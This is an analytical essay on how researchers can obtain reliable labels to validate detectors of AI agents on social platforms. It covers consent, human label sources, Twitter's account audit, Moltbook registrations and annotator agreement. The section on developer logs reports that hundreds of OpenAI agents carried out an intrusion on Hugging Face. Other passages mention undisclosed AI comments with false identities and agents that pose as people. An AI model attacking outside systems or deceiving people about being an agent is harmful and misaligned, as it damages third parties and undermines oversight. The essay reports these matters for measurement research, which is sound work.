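Moltbook is a forum for agents, so members expect to meet them. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments there without telling users. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. People who replied had no chance to refuse to take part in the experiment.

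The Zurich accounts would also have been imperfect labels. A model certainly wrote the text, but the researchers said they had reviewed each comment before posting it, and an agent that posts without human review may behave quite differently.

Researchers can run a validation study without inventing identities or trying to change anyone's opinion. They could ask the moderators for permission, state in each profile that the account belongs to a study, and remove that statement from the data before running the detector. People may respond differently to an account labeled as an agent, which would make the sample a little less natural. This is a reasonable tradeoff for consent, and researchers can reduce the effect by testing detectors that don't use replies.

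Platforms also restrict researchers' agents. Social Media Today's *X Looks to Combat Bots with New Detection Tools* quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warning that accounts without a person tapping the screen will probably be suspended, "even if you're just experimenting". He suggested using the official API for essential uses. Agents that use it will differ technically from undeclared agents that operate the app or website, so a researcher who follows X's rules gets a less representative sample.

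Even a private test site doesn't remove every risk to outsiders. Fayolle and colleagues report that in extremely rare cases their agents left the site and visited someone else's. They were watching the runs and found no harm, but a study with thousands of unattended visits would need technical limits on which sites its agents can reach.

### What researchers decide for their agents

In all these experiments, researchers made choices that users or operators would normally make, and a detector may react to those choices. The wording of a prompt alone can change the behaviour under study. In Wang and colleagues' forum task, one sentence in the prompt told the agents to type their replies instead of pasting them. Only Claude changed its method in response, and it began pressing keys. A detector that looks for keystrokes would therefore have had more of them to detect in that task than in the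 other two.

They also told the agents to book the flight without waiting for permission, so this sample has no pauses for user approval. Many users would want to approve a purchase, and the time an agent spent waiting for their answer could make its visit look more human.

The schedules of researchers' agents can be just as artificial. Wilson and colleagues woke their agents about every 20 minutes and gave them a fixed routine of checking notifications, reading the feed, finding three interesting posts and commenting. Agents on Moltbook normally wake at intervals of four hours or more, so these woke at least 12 times as often. The researchers also sometimes restarted sessions by hand, which would have made some intervals irregular. A timing rule like Li's could misclassify such irregularity as human influence when the cause was only a technical fault.

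A product's name alone doesn't identify the version precisely enough. Wang and colleagues ran Skyvern's open-source version on their own computers, while Fayolle and colleagues used the company's cloud service, which runs in a different browser and reports 32 processor cores. A detector could catch only one of these versions. ChatGPT Agent runs only in OpenAI's cloud, and both groups recorded 13 cores and the same screen size for it, so a label from one study is more likely to hold for the other.

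Collecting the same number of visits from each product is sensible for comparing products but wrong for estimating overall sensitivity. Suppose a detector catches 95% of one agent's visits and 20% of another's. With 1,000 visits from each, its measured sensitivity is 57.5%. If the second agent accounts for nine in ten agent visits on the platform, the detector's true sensitivity there is 27.5%. If researchers report results for each product, others can recalculate the average when better usage data become available.

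Recruiting people who already use agents would remove several of these problems. The owners would supply their own prompts, versions and schedules, and confirm which visits or posts came from the agent. But owners who volunteer are likely to be open about their agents, so the sample would contain few that anyone is trying to hide.

### Where known humans come from

A detector's specificity is measured on the human part of the sample, which usually gets less attention. Wang and colleagues collected 7,000 agent visits and 546 human ones, and Xu and Li's shopping experiment had only 12 human participants. Researchers can find people in several ways, and each gives a different kind of evidence that they are human.

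| Source of human labels | What the label shows | Who is missing or rare |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited participants | A known person agreed to do the task | People unlike the recruits |
| Accounts that passed a CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle once | People who ignored the invitation |
| Accounts that answered a question | The account replied sensibly | People outside the group that received the question |
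| Verified celebrities | The account belongs to a real, known person | Ordinary users |
| Accounts that passed X's liveness check | A person was present at the time of the check | People whom X never suspected |

Recruited participants provide the strongest labels, particularly if a researcher watches them. The unsupervised students who received extra credit in the FP-Agent study could have handed the task to an agent. There is no sign that they did, and the near-perfect separation between their visits and the agents' suggests that few did. But researchers can't use this separation to clean the labels, because discarding "humans" who behave like agents would guarantee high specificity.

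One Twitter dataset contains accounts that followed a research project called @TheFakeProject and completed a CAPTCHA. In 2015 this was reasonable evidence that a person ran the account, although it showed only that someone had been present once. The owner could have scheduled every later post with software. The evidence is weaker today because some agents can solve CAPTCHAs.

The human accounts in another popular dataset were labelled human because they had replied sensibly to a question. According to Hays and colleagues, they came from a project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". A classifier could therefore recognise the humans by that one word. The method also no longer provides good labels, because a language model can now answer a question about an earthquake as easily as a person can.

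Celebrities are real people, but their accounts are very unlike most others because they have enormous followings and staff may write their posts. TwiBot-2020, a dataset of about 8,300 accounts, automatically labelled verified accounts as human. Hays and colleagues found that checking only whether an account was verified correctly classified 82% of the accounts, five percentage points below the best detector they found. A detector trained or tested on such data can achieve high specificity by recognising famous people's accounts.

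Some accounts are labeled "human" only because there is no evidence to the contrary. In a 2013 dataset, the 10,000 genuine accounts were those that hadn't posted a link known to be malicious, so a spammer who avoided such links would have counted as genuine.

### People whom X already suspects

In October 2026, X began a new kind of check on accounts that its systems flag as possible bots. It asks the user to submit a selfie video or to confirm with Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint scans (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to let users wave a hand in front of the camera. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026) describes the check as a requirement for flagged accounts.

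An account that passes a camera check has a person behind it, but that person may not be writing the posts. An agent's owner can wave at the camera and then let the agent continue. The label is therefore good evidence that the account isn't part of a fully unattended bot farm, but only weak evidence that it isn't an agent with an attentive owner.

The accounts that pass X's check are also an unusual sample, because X sends the check only to accounts that its own detector has flagged. The genuine people who pass are therefore that detector's false alarms, and its specificity measured on them alone would be zero. Another detector that uses similar signals would also have a much lower specificity on them than on X's users as a whole. Celebrities and volunteers, by contrast, are easy for detectors to classify.

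Failing or ignoring the check doesn't show that an agent runs the account. Some people will refuse to send X a video of their face, and others will have stopped using the account. If X ever shares the results, researchers could use the accounts that pass as a sample of people who are hard to tell from agents, after checking that an agent doesn't write the posts. They could use it alongside a separate sample of everyone else.

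### Why easy humans raise specificity

Suppose 81,000 of the 90,000 people on the example platform post in ordinary ways, and the detector flags 1% of them, or 810. The other 9,000 post very often or rely heavily on AI tools, and it flags 21% of them, or 1,890. In total it flags 2,700 people, which gives the specificity of 0.97 used so far. A sample with only ordinary people would give 0.99, and the corrected count would then include many flagged people as agents. A later section calculates how many.

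The detector makes its worst errors mostly on people who resemble agents, whom recruitment tends to miss. In the FP-Agent study, the most useful feature was whether the visitor pasted anything. The students mostly typed, but a person who copies a chatbot's reply into a forum also pastes. A password manager fills in a form without keystrokes, much as Claude does. The second most useful feature was the curve of the mouse's path, but a person who taps on a phone or navigates by keyboard produces no curve.

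All these people are non-agents under the definition used for the count, because a person chooses what to do. Excluding them as "not purely human" would hide the false alarms that matter most. The same applies to a customer service worker who posts hundreds of stock replies a day. Hays and colleagues note that some accounts, such as semi-automated ones, may fit neither label. Researchers should keep those accounts in the sample, decide in advance how the definition treats them, and report how much the results would change if they were treated the other way.

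Recruits could work as they normally do, with whatever devices, chatbots and form-filling tools they like, while a screen recording shows that they haven't handed the task to an agent. Researchers could also recruit social media managers and others who post for a living. Another possible source is accounts that detectors have reportedly misclassified. One existing dataset contains about 500 accounts that users of Botometer, a well-known bot detector, reported as wrongly classified, and 380 of them are labeled human. The dataset is too selective to estimate overall specificity, but it includes hard-to-classify people whom other samples miss.

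### How quickly the labels age

Changes in agents can make a validation sample outdated within months. Fayolle and colleagues collected data over four months, including one month of active tests, and several tools changed noticeably during that period. They used three successive releases of BrowserUse, all newer than the version Wang and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser features change during their study, probably because OpenAI updated the agent.

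A small edit to an agent's software can make a detector's measured sensitivity out of date. Skyvern's code sets the gap between keystrokes to 10 milliseconds, and a programmer could replace that with random delays around 120 milliseconds, the students' average. The visits already in the sample would still be labeled correctly, since Skyvern made them. But a detector that relied on typing speed could immediately lose much of its sensitivity to new Skyvern visits, while its sensitivity measured on the old sample would remain high.

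Researchers can make an experiment repeatable by freezing an open-source agent at one version, as Wang and colleagues did, but the public can still update the agents they use. Researchers usually can't freeze commercial agents. Repeating a small set of standard tasks every month with current versions would show when the detector's sensitivity starts to change. Running the same tasks with one frozen agent would help to distinguish changes in the agents from changes in the website or the detector.

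The human half of the sample can become outdated in two ways. People's habits change, so those who typed everything in 2024 may paste from a chatbot in 2026, and a specificity measured on their older behaviour will then be too high. An account can also get a new owner or start being run by an agent, so the accounts that passed a CAPTCHA in 2015 may not all be human now. Every human label needs a date, and researchers should repeat the check close to the time of the count.

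Even a newly recorded label is hard to apply to a whole visit in browsers such as Atlas and Comet, because a person and an agent can take turns. A person can search for a flight, let the agent compare prices and then take over again to pay, all in the same window and under the same account. Researchers who run such sessions should record the time of each handover and label the parts separately.

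## Records held by platforms and AI developers

When other people run the agents, researchers have no log of who did what. The platform has part of that information, since it can see how each account connects and posts, and the company whose model drives the agent may have another part. These records can cover agents that no operator would volunteer for a study. But companies keep them to run a service, charge for it or enforce rules, so the records often show something other than whether an account is an AI agent.

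| Record | Usual holder | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credentials, the secret keys that let programs use a service | Platform | Someone or something posted with a particular key | Whether a language model chose the post |
| Device and login data | Platform | Which accounts share a machine, network or phone number | Whether a person or a program was using the machine |
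| Payment details | Platform or AI developer | Which accounts have the same payer | Who or what uses the accounts |
| Model-call logs | AI developer | A model produced a particular text or command | Whether the result reached the site, and in what form |

A platform's record of a post and an AI developer's log of the same action, made seconds apart, would together make an excellent label. But the two records usually belong to different companies that have little reason to share them.

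### Twitter's audit of random accounts

Twitter's internal audit is unusually well documented, although it was designed to measure false and spam accounts, not AI agents. In its annual report for 2021, the company estimated that such accounts made up fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU), meaning accounts that log in or otherwise authenticate and use the service on a given day. mDAU averaged 217 million in the last quarter of 2021 (Twitter, 2022). Elon Musk disputed the estimate when he tried to withdraw from buying the company in July 2022, and the resulting lawsuit made more of the audit's method public.

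Twitter (2022) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a June 2022 letter that its staff drew thousands of accounts at random from mDAU each quarter. Several trained reviewers independently examined each account, using public information, such as the profile, and private information, such as contact details and how the account was registered. An account counted as false or spam if it broke any of Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation. In its August reply to Musk's counterclaims, Twitter (2022) gave the sample size as 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter.

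Musk objected that 100 accounts were a tiny fraction of daily users. Twitter correctly called this an elementary statistical error. If 5% of accounts are false, a random sample of 9,000 has a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, whether it comes from one million accounts or 217 million. Musk's stronger objection was that Twitter's executives couldn't explain how the company chose the accounts or what criteria the reviewers applied. A large sample doesn't correct a biased selection or a bad criterion. Twitter replied that the selection was random and that it had explained the criteria.

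Because the audit samples accounts daily, the 5% refers to the share of false accounts on a typical day, not their share of all accounts active during the quarter. An account active every day is about 90 times as likely to enter a quarter's sample as one active on a single day. If agents run on schedules and people come and go, a daily audit would therefore give a higher share of agents than a count of all the quarter's accounts.

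A researcher can't convert Twitter's estimate into a number of agents, because the reviewers labelled rule violations. A weather bot that follows the rules is neither false nor spam, while a person who runs five fake accounts by hand may well be breaking them. AI agents may or may not break the rules, so the 5% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on their share.

The design would suit an agent count very well if reviewers answered a different question. A random sample from the target population avoids the selection problem that affects declarations, honeypots and volunteers. If such an audit of the example platform found 900 agents among 9,000 accounts, and the group measured its detector's error rates on those accounts, the standard error of the corrected share would fall from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.45. The audit alone would estimate the share with a standard error of about 0.32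 points, so the group wouldn't need the detector for that period. It could still use the measured error rates to count agents between audits, for as long as those rates held.

Whether reviewers could recognise agents is less certain. Even for spam, Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, doubted that outsiders could make the estimate, because it needed private information that Twitter couldn't share (Fortune, 2022). Columbia Journalism Review lists IP addresses, phone numbers and locations among that information. Agrawal also warned that some of the most dangerous spam accounts can look legitimate.

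Outside estimates varied widely. The security firm Cyabra first estimated 13.7% from public data, according to ABC 17 News. Two analyses done for Musk in early July gave 5.3% and 11%, Twitter's lawyer told the court (International Business Times, 2022). In his counterclaims, Musk suggested that a third of visible accounts might be false or spam. That figure came partly from a public tool that, as Twitter pointed out, had also marked Musk's own account as a likely bot. These estimates cover different populations and use different definitions, so their spread doesn't show which of them was wrong.

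Private records contain mistakes too. Twitter acknowledged in its letter that from March 2019 until the end of 2021 it had counted some inactive accounts as active, because when a person used one account, the system also counted every account linked to it. The error was under 1% of mDAU in the quarters Twitter could recalculate, but it no longer had the data for earlier ones. A researcher who wants to relabel old accounts under a new definition may also find that the evidence is gone.

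### Why a takedown list is not a census

Platforms also keep lists of accounts they have suspended or removed, but these lists record decisions to enforce rules and don't reliably identify bots. X's *Platform Manipulation* page describes spam that exploits popular topics to sell things, political amplification, and the coordinated use of multiple or fake accounts, all of which people can do by hand. An AI agent that behaves politely may break none of these rules and never appear on the list.

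Accounts can also be restricted because of how their owners respond to a check. X may ask the owner of a suspicious account to verify a phone number or complete a CAPTCHA. An agent can keep operating if its owner complies, while a person who ignores the request may lose access. In 2022 Twitter reported locking millions of accounts a week that couldn't pass such checks, so a list that includes locked accounts could contain many real people.

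The length of a takedown list does not indicate how many bad accounts are active. Twitter wrote that it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day, during or shortly after their creation. That is more than 90 million a quarter, equal to about two-fifths of its 217 million daily users, yet its audit found that fewer than 5% of those users were false or spam. Both figures can be true because an account removed after ten minutes adds one to the list but hardly affects the number active on a given day.

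Treating every account that the platform didn't suspend as human causes a worse problem. Suppose the example platform has identified and suspended 1,000 of its 10,000 agents, and that the detector had already scored all 100,000 accounts. It flagged 59% of the suspended agents. The accounts treated as human include 90,000 people, of whom it flagged 2,700, and 9,000 undiscovered agents, of which it flagged 5,310. Measured specificity is then about 0.919, and the corrected estimate of the share of accounts that are agents is 1%, while the true share is 10%.

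That 1% equals the share of accounts the platform suspended because the correction formula uses the detector's flags to recover the share of accounts in each group the labels define. If the labels divide the whole population into suspended and not suspended, the formula returns the suspended share, however good or bad the detector is. The researcher could get the same figure by counting the accounts on the suspension list.

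Takedown lists can still supply examples of agents if the platform records the reason and evidence for each decision. A researcher could keep only the cases with evidence that a language model chose the actions, and exclude any decisions overturned on appeal. The remaining cases would still over-represent agents that the platform's own detector catches, a form of verification bias covered in the section on sampling designs. Platforms rarely supply this much detail, and Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep their removal systems secret.

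### Developer logs and the Hugging Face intrusion

An AI developer can sometimes identify agents that the affected site cannot. Intruders attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face could examine what had happened on its servers, but the missing label came from OpenAI's records of what its agents had been doing.

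These records can also distinguish individual agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. A site operator who sees only incoming requests would struggle to tell how many agents sent them, or whether any did.

OpenAI's attribution is more credible because it embarrassed the company. A developer's denial would deserve less weight, since the developer might want to avoid blame or have searched incomplete logs. Even an honest search that found no match would show only that the developer had no record of the visit, because another company's model could have been responsible. Operators can also run openly available models on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no log. A validation sample built from developer records would therefore contain mostly agents that use commercial models,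 and few from operators who avoid those models to escape notice.

A record that a model wrote a comment doesn't show whether an agent posted it or a person copied it from a chatbot. A logged command to press the "reply" button under a particular post is much better evidence of an agent, especially if the platform received that reply a second later. Matching the developer's logs to the platform's by text alone would produce errors with short comments such as "DM me", which many accounts might post in the same minute.

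A full log could also help determine whether an agent acted autonomously, which outside observers can rarely establish for a single post. It might show whether the agent posted after a scheduled wake-up or after its owner typed an instruction. Researchers who studied Moltbook had no such logs and relied on registrations and posting times.

### Moltbook's registration records

Moltbook was for agents only, so its registration list seems to provide perfect labels, and some researchers have used it that way. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes every participant as an agent driven by a language model, with no human users in the loop. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, likewise write that only verified AI agents can post and people can only watch.

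The security failures described earlier contradict this. About 17,000 owners were behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Li explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that anyone could inflate the number of agents with a simple program that registered them in a loop. The exposed database also contained the agents' API keys. While the keys were public, even Moltbook's own record of which key had submitted a post couldn't show whether the registered agent or a stranger had used that key.

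Passing Moltbook's arithmetic challenge doesn't prove that an AI agent runs the account. 10a Labs (2026) notes in *When Agents Talk* that people can solve the challenge by hand or with a language model, then post through their own program. The company found two spam campaigns that posted in bursts, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. That speed is strong evidence of software, but the software could have been a script rather than an AI agent.

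Most registered agents also never did anything visible. 10a Labs collected posts from about 39,500 accounts in the platform's first seventeen days, which is under 3% of 1.5 million. Sources disagree on the number of registrations. 10a Labs gives more than 1.5 million on 27 February, while Li, Ma and colleagues give more than 2.6 million on 12 February. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, found only 3,479 authors in the fifteen days from 19 April. Using the registration total as the number of active agents on Moltbook in that period would overstate it by a factor of several hundred.

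Cha and Kim are also more careful about the label. They write that they can't verify that all accounts are non-human, and they treat a very high posting volume only as evidence of automation. The busiest account in their data posted 6,384 times in fifteen days, or about once every 3.4 minutes.

The owner data would still help researchers design a sample. Agents that share an owner may share a model, a schedule and much of their prompt, so 100 of them provide far less information than 100 agents with different owners. In Li's early data, 31% of 22,020 agents had names that suggested mass registration, such as a shared name with different numbers. The largest group had 167 members. Researchers could choose owners at random, take one or two agents from each, and weight the results by how many agents each owner has.

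An owner in these records isn't necessarily a separate person. Li identified 18,651 Twitter accounts that owned agents, and 30.9% of them had no followers. Many could be spare accounts belonging to the same people. In the larger dataset, 174,282 of 447,043 comments (39%) had a blank author field, so an outside researcher couldn't connect them to any registration.

### *The Moltbook Illusion* and its check

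Li's timing rule is an attempt to infer from posting times what the registrations left out. It measures how uneven the gaps between an account's posts are, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average). The rule classifies an account as autonomous if this value is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1, and undecided if it is in between.

Li classified only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors (18%). Li labelled 15.3% of these accounts autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, which is 2.7% and 9.6% of all authors. 10a Labs cites Li as estimating that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence, but Li's data support this only for accounts with at least five posts, and the other 82% could be quite different.

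Li's main check on the rule used the 44-hour shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. The 36.9% baseline is inconsistent with the 54.8% reported elsewhere, and the two figures come from different versions of the analysis.

| | Earlier analysis | Extended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of posts | 3 | 5 |
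| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced | 36.9% | 54.8% |

The 36.9% comes from the earlier analysis, which has 2,877 human-influenced accounts out of 7,807. Li apparently kept the old comparison when extending the data. Compared with 54.8%, the early returners would be 1.6 times as likely as other accounts to be irregular, instead of 2.4 times. But that comparison isn't fair either, unless Li also reclassifies the early returners under the newer rule.

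The shutdown also creates irregular timing. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, would have 18 gaps of four hours and one of 44, with an average of 6.1 hours and a standard deviation of 8.9. Its coefficient of variation would be about 1.5, so the rule would classify it as human-influenced even though nobody told it to post anything. The agent would need almost 13 days of perfectly regular posts to bring the value back below 1, and the whole study covered 14 days.

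Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown would usually look irregular. Such accounts were probably common among those that came back in the first six hours, while the overall figure also includes accounts that posted only before or only after the shutdown. The 87.7% could therefore be high even if human-operated agents came back no sooner than the others. Li could test this by excluding that gap and reclassifying the accounts.

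The dates of the shutdown are also unclear. According to one passage, the platform went offline on 31 January at about 17:35 UTC and returned on 3 February at about 13:25, about 68 hours later. Another passage gives the start as 1 February, which would fit the 44 hours. With either start date, the platform should have been offline throughout 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments on that day from the four prolific accounts described earlier.

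The lack of association between regularity and content or owner profiles, noted above, appears only in the extended data. In the earlier analysis, the share of agents whose owners had no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the most irregular, and promotional content rose too. In the extended data, Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 for both. Li still describes the signals as converging in the abstract.

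Li's classes are therefore too uncertain to use as validation labels. Li suggests an experiment in which researchers know which agents receive human prompts. Researchers could also ask a random sample of owners for their agents' logs. OpenClaw, the framework behind these agents, runs on the owner's device, so many owners should be able to show what triggered each post. Some would refuse, probably including those who wrote the posts themselves.

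### Getting error rates without getting the accounts

Outside researchers rarely have access to any of these records, and the companies that hold them have an interest in the result. Twitter, for example, sold advertising based on its user numbers. A platform that wants to look safe gains from a low estimate of the number of agents, while a buyer who wants to leave a deal gains from a high one. Hays and colleagues warn that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how common bots are. *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty and the need for an independent auditing of accounts* argues for outside audits and notes that policy initiatives rarely require them.

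Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is one way for researchers to get platform data. It requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and a company can ask for changes to a request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken the company's security. A study of undeclared agents could qualify, because the Act requires these companies to consider automated exploitation of their services when they assess risks. However, if a platform has never audited its accounts for agents, researchers may have to label the data themselves. Article 40 is also little help for studying a small platform such as Moltbook, or for a study that needs a model developer's logs.

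Privacy is a real obstacle to sharing records, as well as a convenient excuse. The order in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al* (McCormick, 2022) shows one compromise. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, called the requests from Musk's side "absurdly broad" and instead ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts from its last audit of 2021, along with documents showing how it had selected them. Because the data were highly sensitive, only an agreed list of lawyers and data scientists could see them. A researcher who wants to check an audit similarly needs a modest random sample and proof that it was random.

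Researchers can estimate error rates without seeing the accounts by giving the platform a fixed version of their detector to run on its audited sample. The platform then returns four counts, which for the audit of 9,000 accounts imagined above would be 531 agents flagged, 369 agents missed, 243 non-agents flagged and 7,857 non-agents left alone. Sensitivity is 531/900, or 0.59, and specificity is 7,857/8,100, or 0.97. A developer could similarly use its logs to report how many of the flagged and unflagged visits in a random sample match its agents' actions, without releasing any prompts. Because a visitor without a match isn't necessarily human, those counts would help mainly with sensitivity.

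This arrangement protects users but gives researchers less protection from a dishonest platform, whose staff could drop awkward cases or change labels after seeing the detector's output. To prevent this, the platform could deposit the sample and its labels with an independent auditor before receiving the detector. The auditor could then recheck a random selection of cases, including some that the platform labelled as human. With the auditor's agreement, researchers could also run a few agents of their own on the platform to check whether its reviewers label them correctly.

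Researchers will often want separate error rates for different languages or types of account, but results for small groups can reveal individuals. If a table shows one agent among the accounts from a small town, people may be able to work out which account it is. The platform can combine small groups or add a little random noise to each count. An error of five accounts would change a sensitivity based on 900 agents by about half a percentage point, but one based on 20 agents by 25 points. Groups that small need a larger audit before their error rates are worth publishing.

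## Human annotation and what agreement between annotators shows

Twitter's audit depended on trained reviewers who classified each account. Outside researchers can label accounts in the same way, although they see only public information. They need no help from operators or platforms and, like Twitter, can work from a random sample of the target population. But annotators make mistakes, and researchers usually have no more reliable labels to check theirs against, so they report how often the annotators agree.

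Most of the agreement figures below come from studies of Twitter, Weibo and GitHub between 2017 and 2024, and they mainly concern scripted bots. They are outdated as evidence of how well people recognise today's AI agents, but a new study of agents would still involve the same procedural choices and arithmetic.

### What annotators see and how they settle disputes

Varol and colleagues had four volunteers label 3,000 Twitter accounts from their public profiles. The volunteers looked at each profile's appearance, posts and exchanges with other users, then chose "human", "bot" or "undecided". They had seen examples of human and bot accounts but had no precise instructions, and they spent about 35 seconds on each account. At least 10% of the accounts went to more than one volunteer so the researchers could measure agreement.

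Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020), in *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots*, looked for bots among accounts that comment on GitHub projects. At least two of the four authors read each account's comments, 20 at a time. They couldn't see the account's name, because a name like "dependabot" would reveal the answer. They could choose "I don't know", and they rated how difficult each decision was. A third rater joined for the difficult cases. The group then discussed the remaining disagreements, sometimes using new evidence such as comment times.

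Larger projects use crowd workers. For *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), Wan, Luo and colleagues collected labels for 100,000 random accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social platform. Each of 315 workers read a guide and labelled 1,000 accounts, along with 20 "standard" accounts whose status was obvious, without being told which ones these were. The researchers kept the 300 workers who got more than 80% of the standard accounts right. Three of these workers labelled each account, and the researchers used the majority label.

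Other studies use more annotators for each account. Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, had four students review every account and settle disputes by discussion. In *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), a "superannotator" resolved disagreements between two postgraduate students.

Discussion between annotators can bring in evidence that one of them missed, but a confident annotator can also talk the others into a mistake. Researchers should save the labels from before any discussion, because only those show how often annotators agree independently.

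### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Two annotators who each call a random 10% of accounts agents will agree on 82% of accounts without any skill. Both will say "agent" for 1% of accounts and "human" for 81%. Cohen's kappa discounts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

To calculate chance agreement, researchers multiply the two annotators' rates of using each label and add the products. If both annotators use one label for 10% of items and the other for 90%, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, such as scores of 4 and 5.

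Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators, who don't have to be the same people for every account. For each account, the researcher calculates the share of pairs of annotators who agree. With three annotators and two labels, this is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if one dissents. The average over all accounts is the observed agreement. To get chance agreement, the researcher squares each label's share of all the labels given and adds the squares. The formula is otherwise the same.

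### Why reported agreement varies so much

In *Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks*, Davoudi, Klein and colleagues (2019) had two professional annotators sort Twitter accounts that had announced a pregnancy. In *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2019) studied Arabic-language accounts that had posted religious hatred. Two members of the team scored each account from 0 to 5 for how much it behaved like a bot, spending about 15 minutes on each.

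| Accounts | Annotators who labelled each account | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, active English-language users (2017) | One or more of four volunteers | 75% of pairs, kappa 0.41 |
| Weibo, random accounts (2024) | Three crowd workers | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| GitHub commenters (2020) | At least two researchers | Kappa 0.84, then 0.96 after discussion |
| Arabic Twitter accounts posting hatred (2019) | Two researchers, on 30 shared accounts | Weighted kappa 0.86 |
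| Twitter, pregnancy announcements (2019) | Two professionals, on 1,000 shared accounts | Kappa 0.93 |
| Twitter, grouped by popularity (2017) | Four students | All four agreed on 81% to 96% |

Some of these differences come from how the studies defined a bot. Davoudi and colleagues used "bot" for any account that didn't appear to post personal information, including companies, clubs and support groups. About 5% of the accounts were "bots", so chance agreement was about 90%, and a kappa of 0.93 means that the two annotators disagreed on only about seven accounts in 1,000. But when the researchers examined 25 "bots" that their best classifier had missed, only one automatically reposted other people's tweets. The labels suited a study of personal health reports but would be useless for counting agents.

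Gilani and colleagues called an account a bot if it consistently involved automation, so accounts such as CNN's counted. Their students' labels matched those of the detector BotOrNot on only 43% to 59% of accounts, depending on the accounts' popularity. Varol and colleagues' volunteers agreed with a detector from the BotOrNot project on 79% of accounts. The samples differed, but the two groups of annotators probably also meant different things by "bot".

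Annotators also agree more when the evidence is plain. Bots on GitHub often post the same comment repeatedly, and Golzadeh and colleagues found no sign that anyone used them maliciously. An AI agent that varies its wording and pretends to be a person gives annotators much less evidence. The later kappa of 0.96 is also high because the raters had discussed their disagreements by then. It shows that they could reach a consensus, but 0.84 better indicates how reliably they worked alone.

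Kappa depends on the share of accounts that are agents, even when the annotators' skill stays the same. If two annotators are each right 82% of the time about both agents and people, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 70% of accounts in any sample. When half the accounts are agents, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.41. When one in ten is an agent, chance agreement rises to 63% and kappa falls to 0.20. A lower kappa on a platform with few agents therefore doesn't show that the annotators there were worse.

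### How accurate annotators must be to reach a given kappa

The figure of 82% comes from working backwards from Varol and colleagues' kappa. Let each annotator be right with probability a. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

In a sample with equal numbers of agents and people, each annotator uses each label half the time, and chance agreement is 0.5. Therefore

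kappa = (a² + (1 − a)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4a² − 4a + 1 = (2a − 1)².

Setting this equal to 0.41 gives 2a − 1 = 0.64 and a = 0.82. The equation has a second solution, a = 0.18, because two annotators who are usually wrong also agree with each other, and kappa alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The balanced sample is a simplification. A kappa of 0.41 with 75% agreement implies chance agreement of about 58%, so the volunteers must have used one label for roughly 70% of accounts. The formula for observed agreement doesn't depend on the balance, so 75% agreement still gives an accuracy of about 85%. Either way, annotators with a "moderate" kappa can mislabel about one account in six.

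A majority vote can improve on this. Three annotators with an accuracy of 0.82 produce a correct majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.55 + 0.36 = 0.91.

Majority voting works only if the annotators' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that 15% of accounts, half of them agents, are so misleading that every annotator gets them wrong, and that each annotator is right about 96.5% of the rest. Individual accuracy is still 82%, but a majority of three is now right only 85% of the time, because extra votes can't correct the labels on the misleading accounts. Because the annotators now make the same mistakes, they agree far more often, and kappa rises from 0.41 to 0.88, which researchers would normally call almost perfect.

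Wan and colleagues measured both agreement and accuracy. The retained workers correctly labelled 93.75% of the standard accounts, but a kappa of 0.43 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 83% under the same assumptions. The standard accounts were chosen for being obvious, so the higher figure is weak evidence of accuracy on the others. It also partly reflects selection, because the researchers used the same 20 accounts to decide which workers to keep.

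### Tests on accounts whose status is already known

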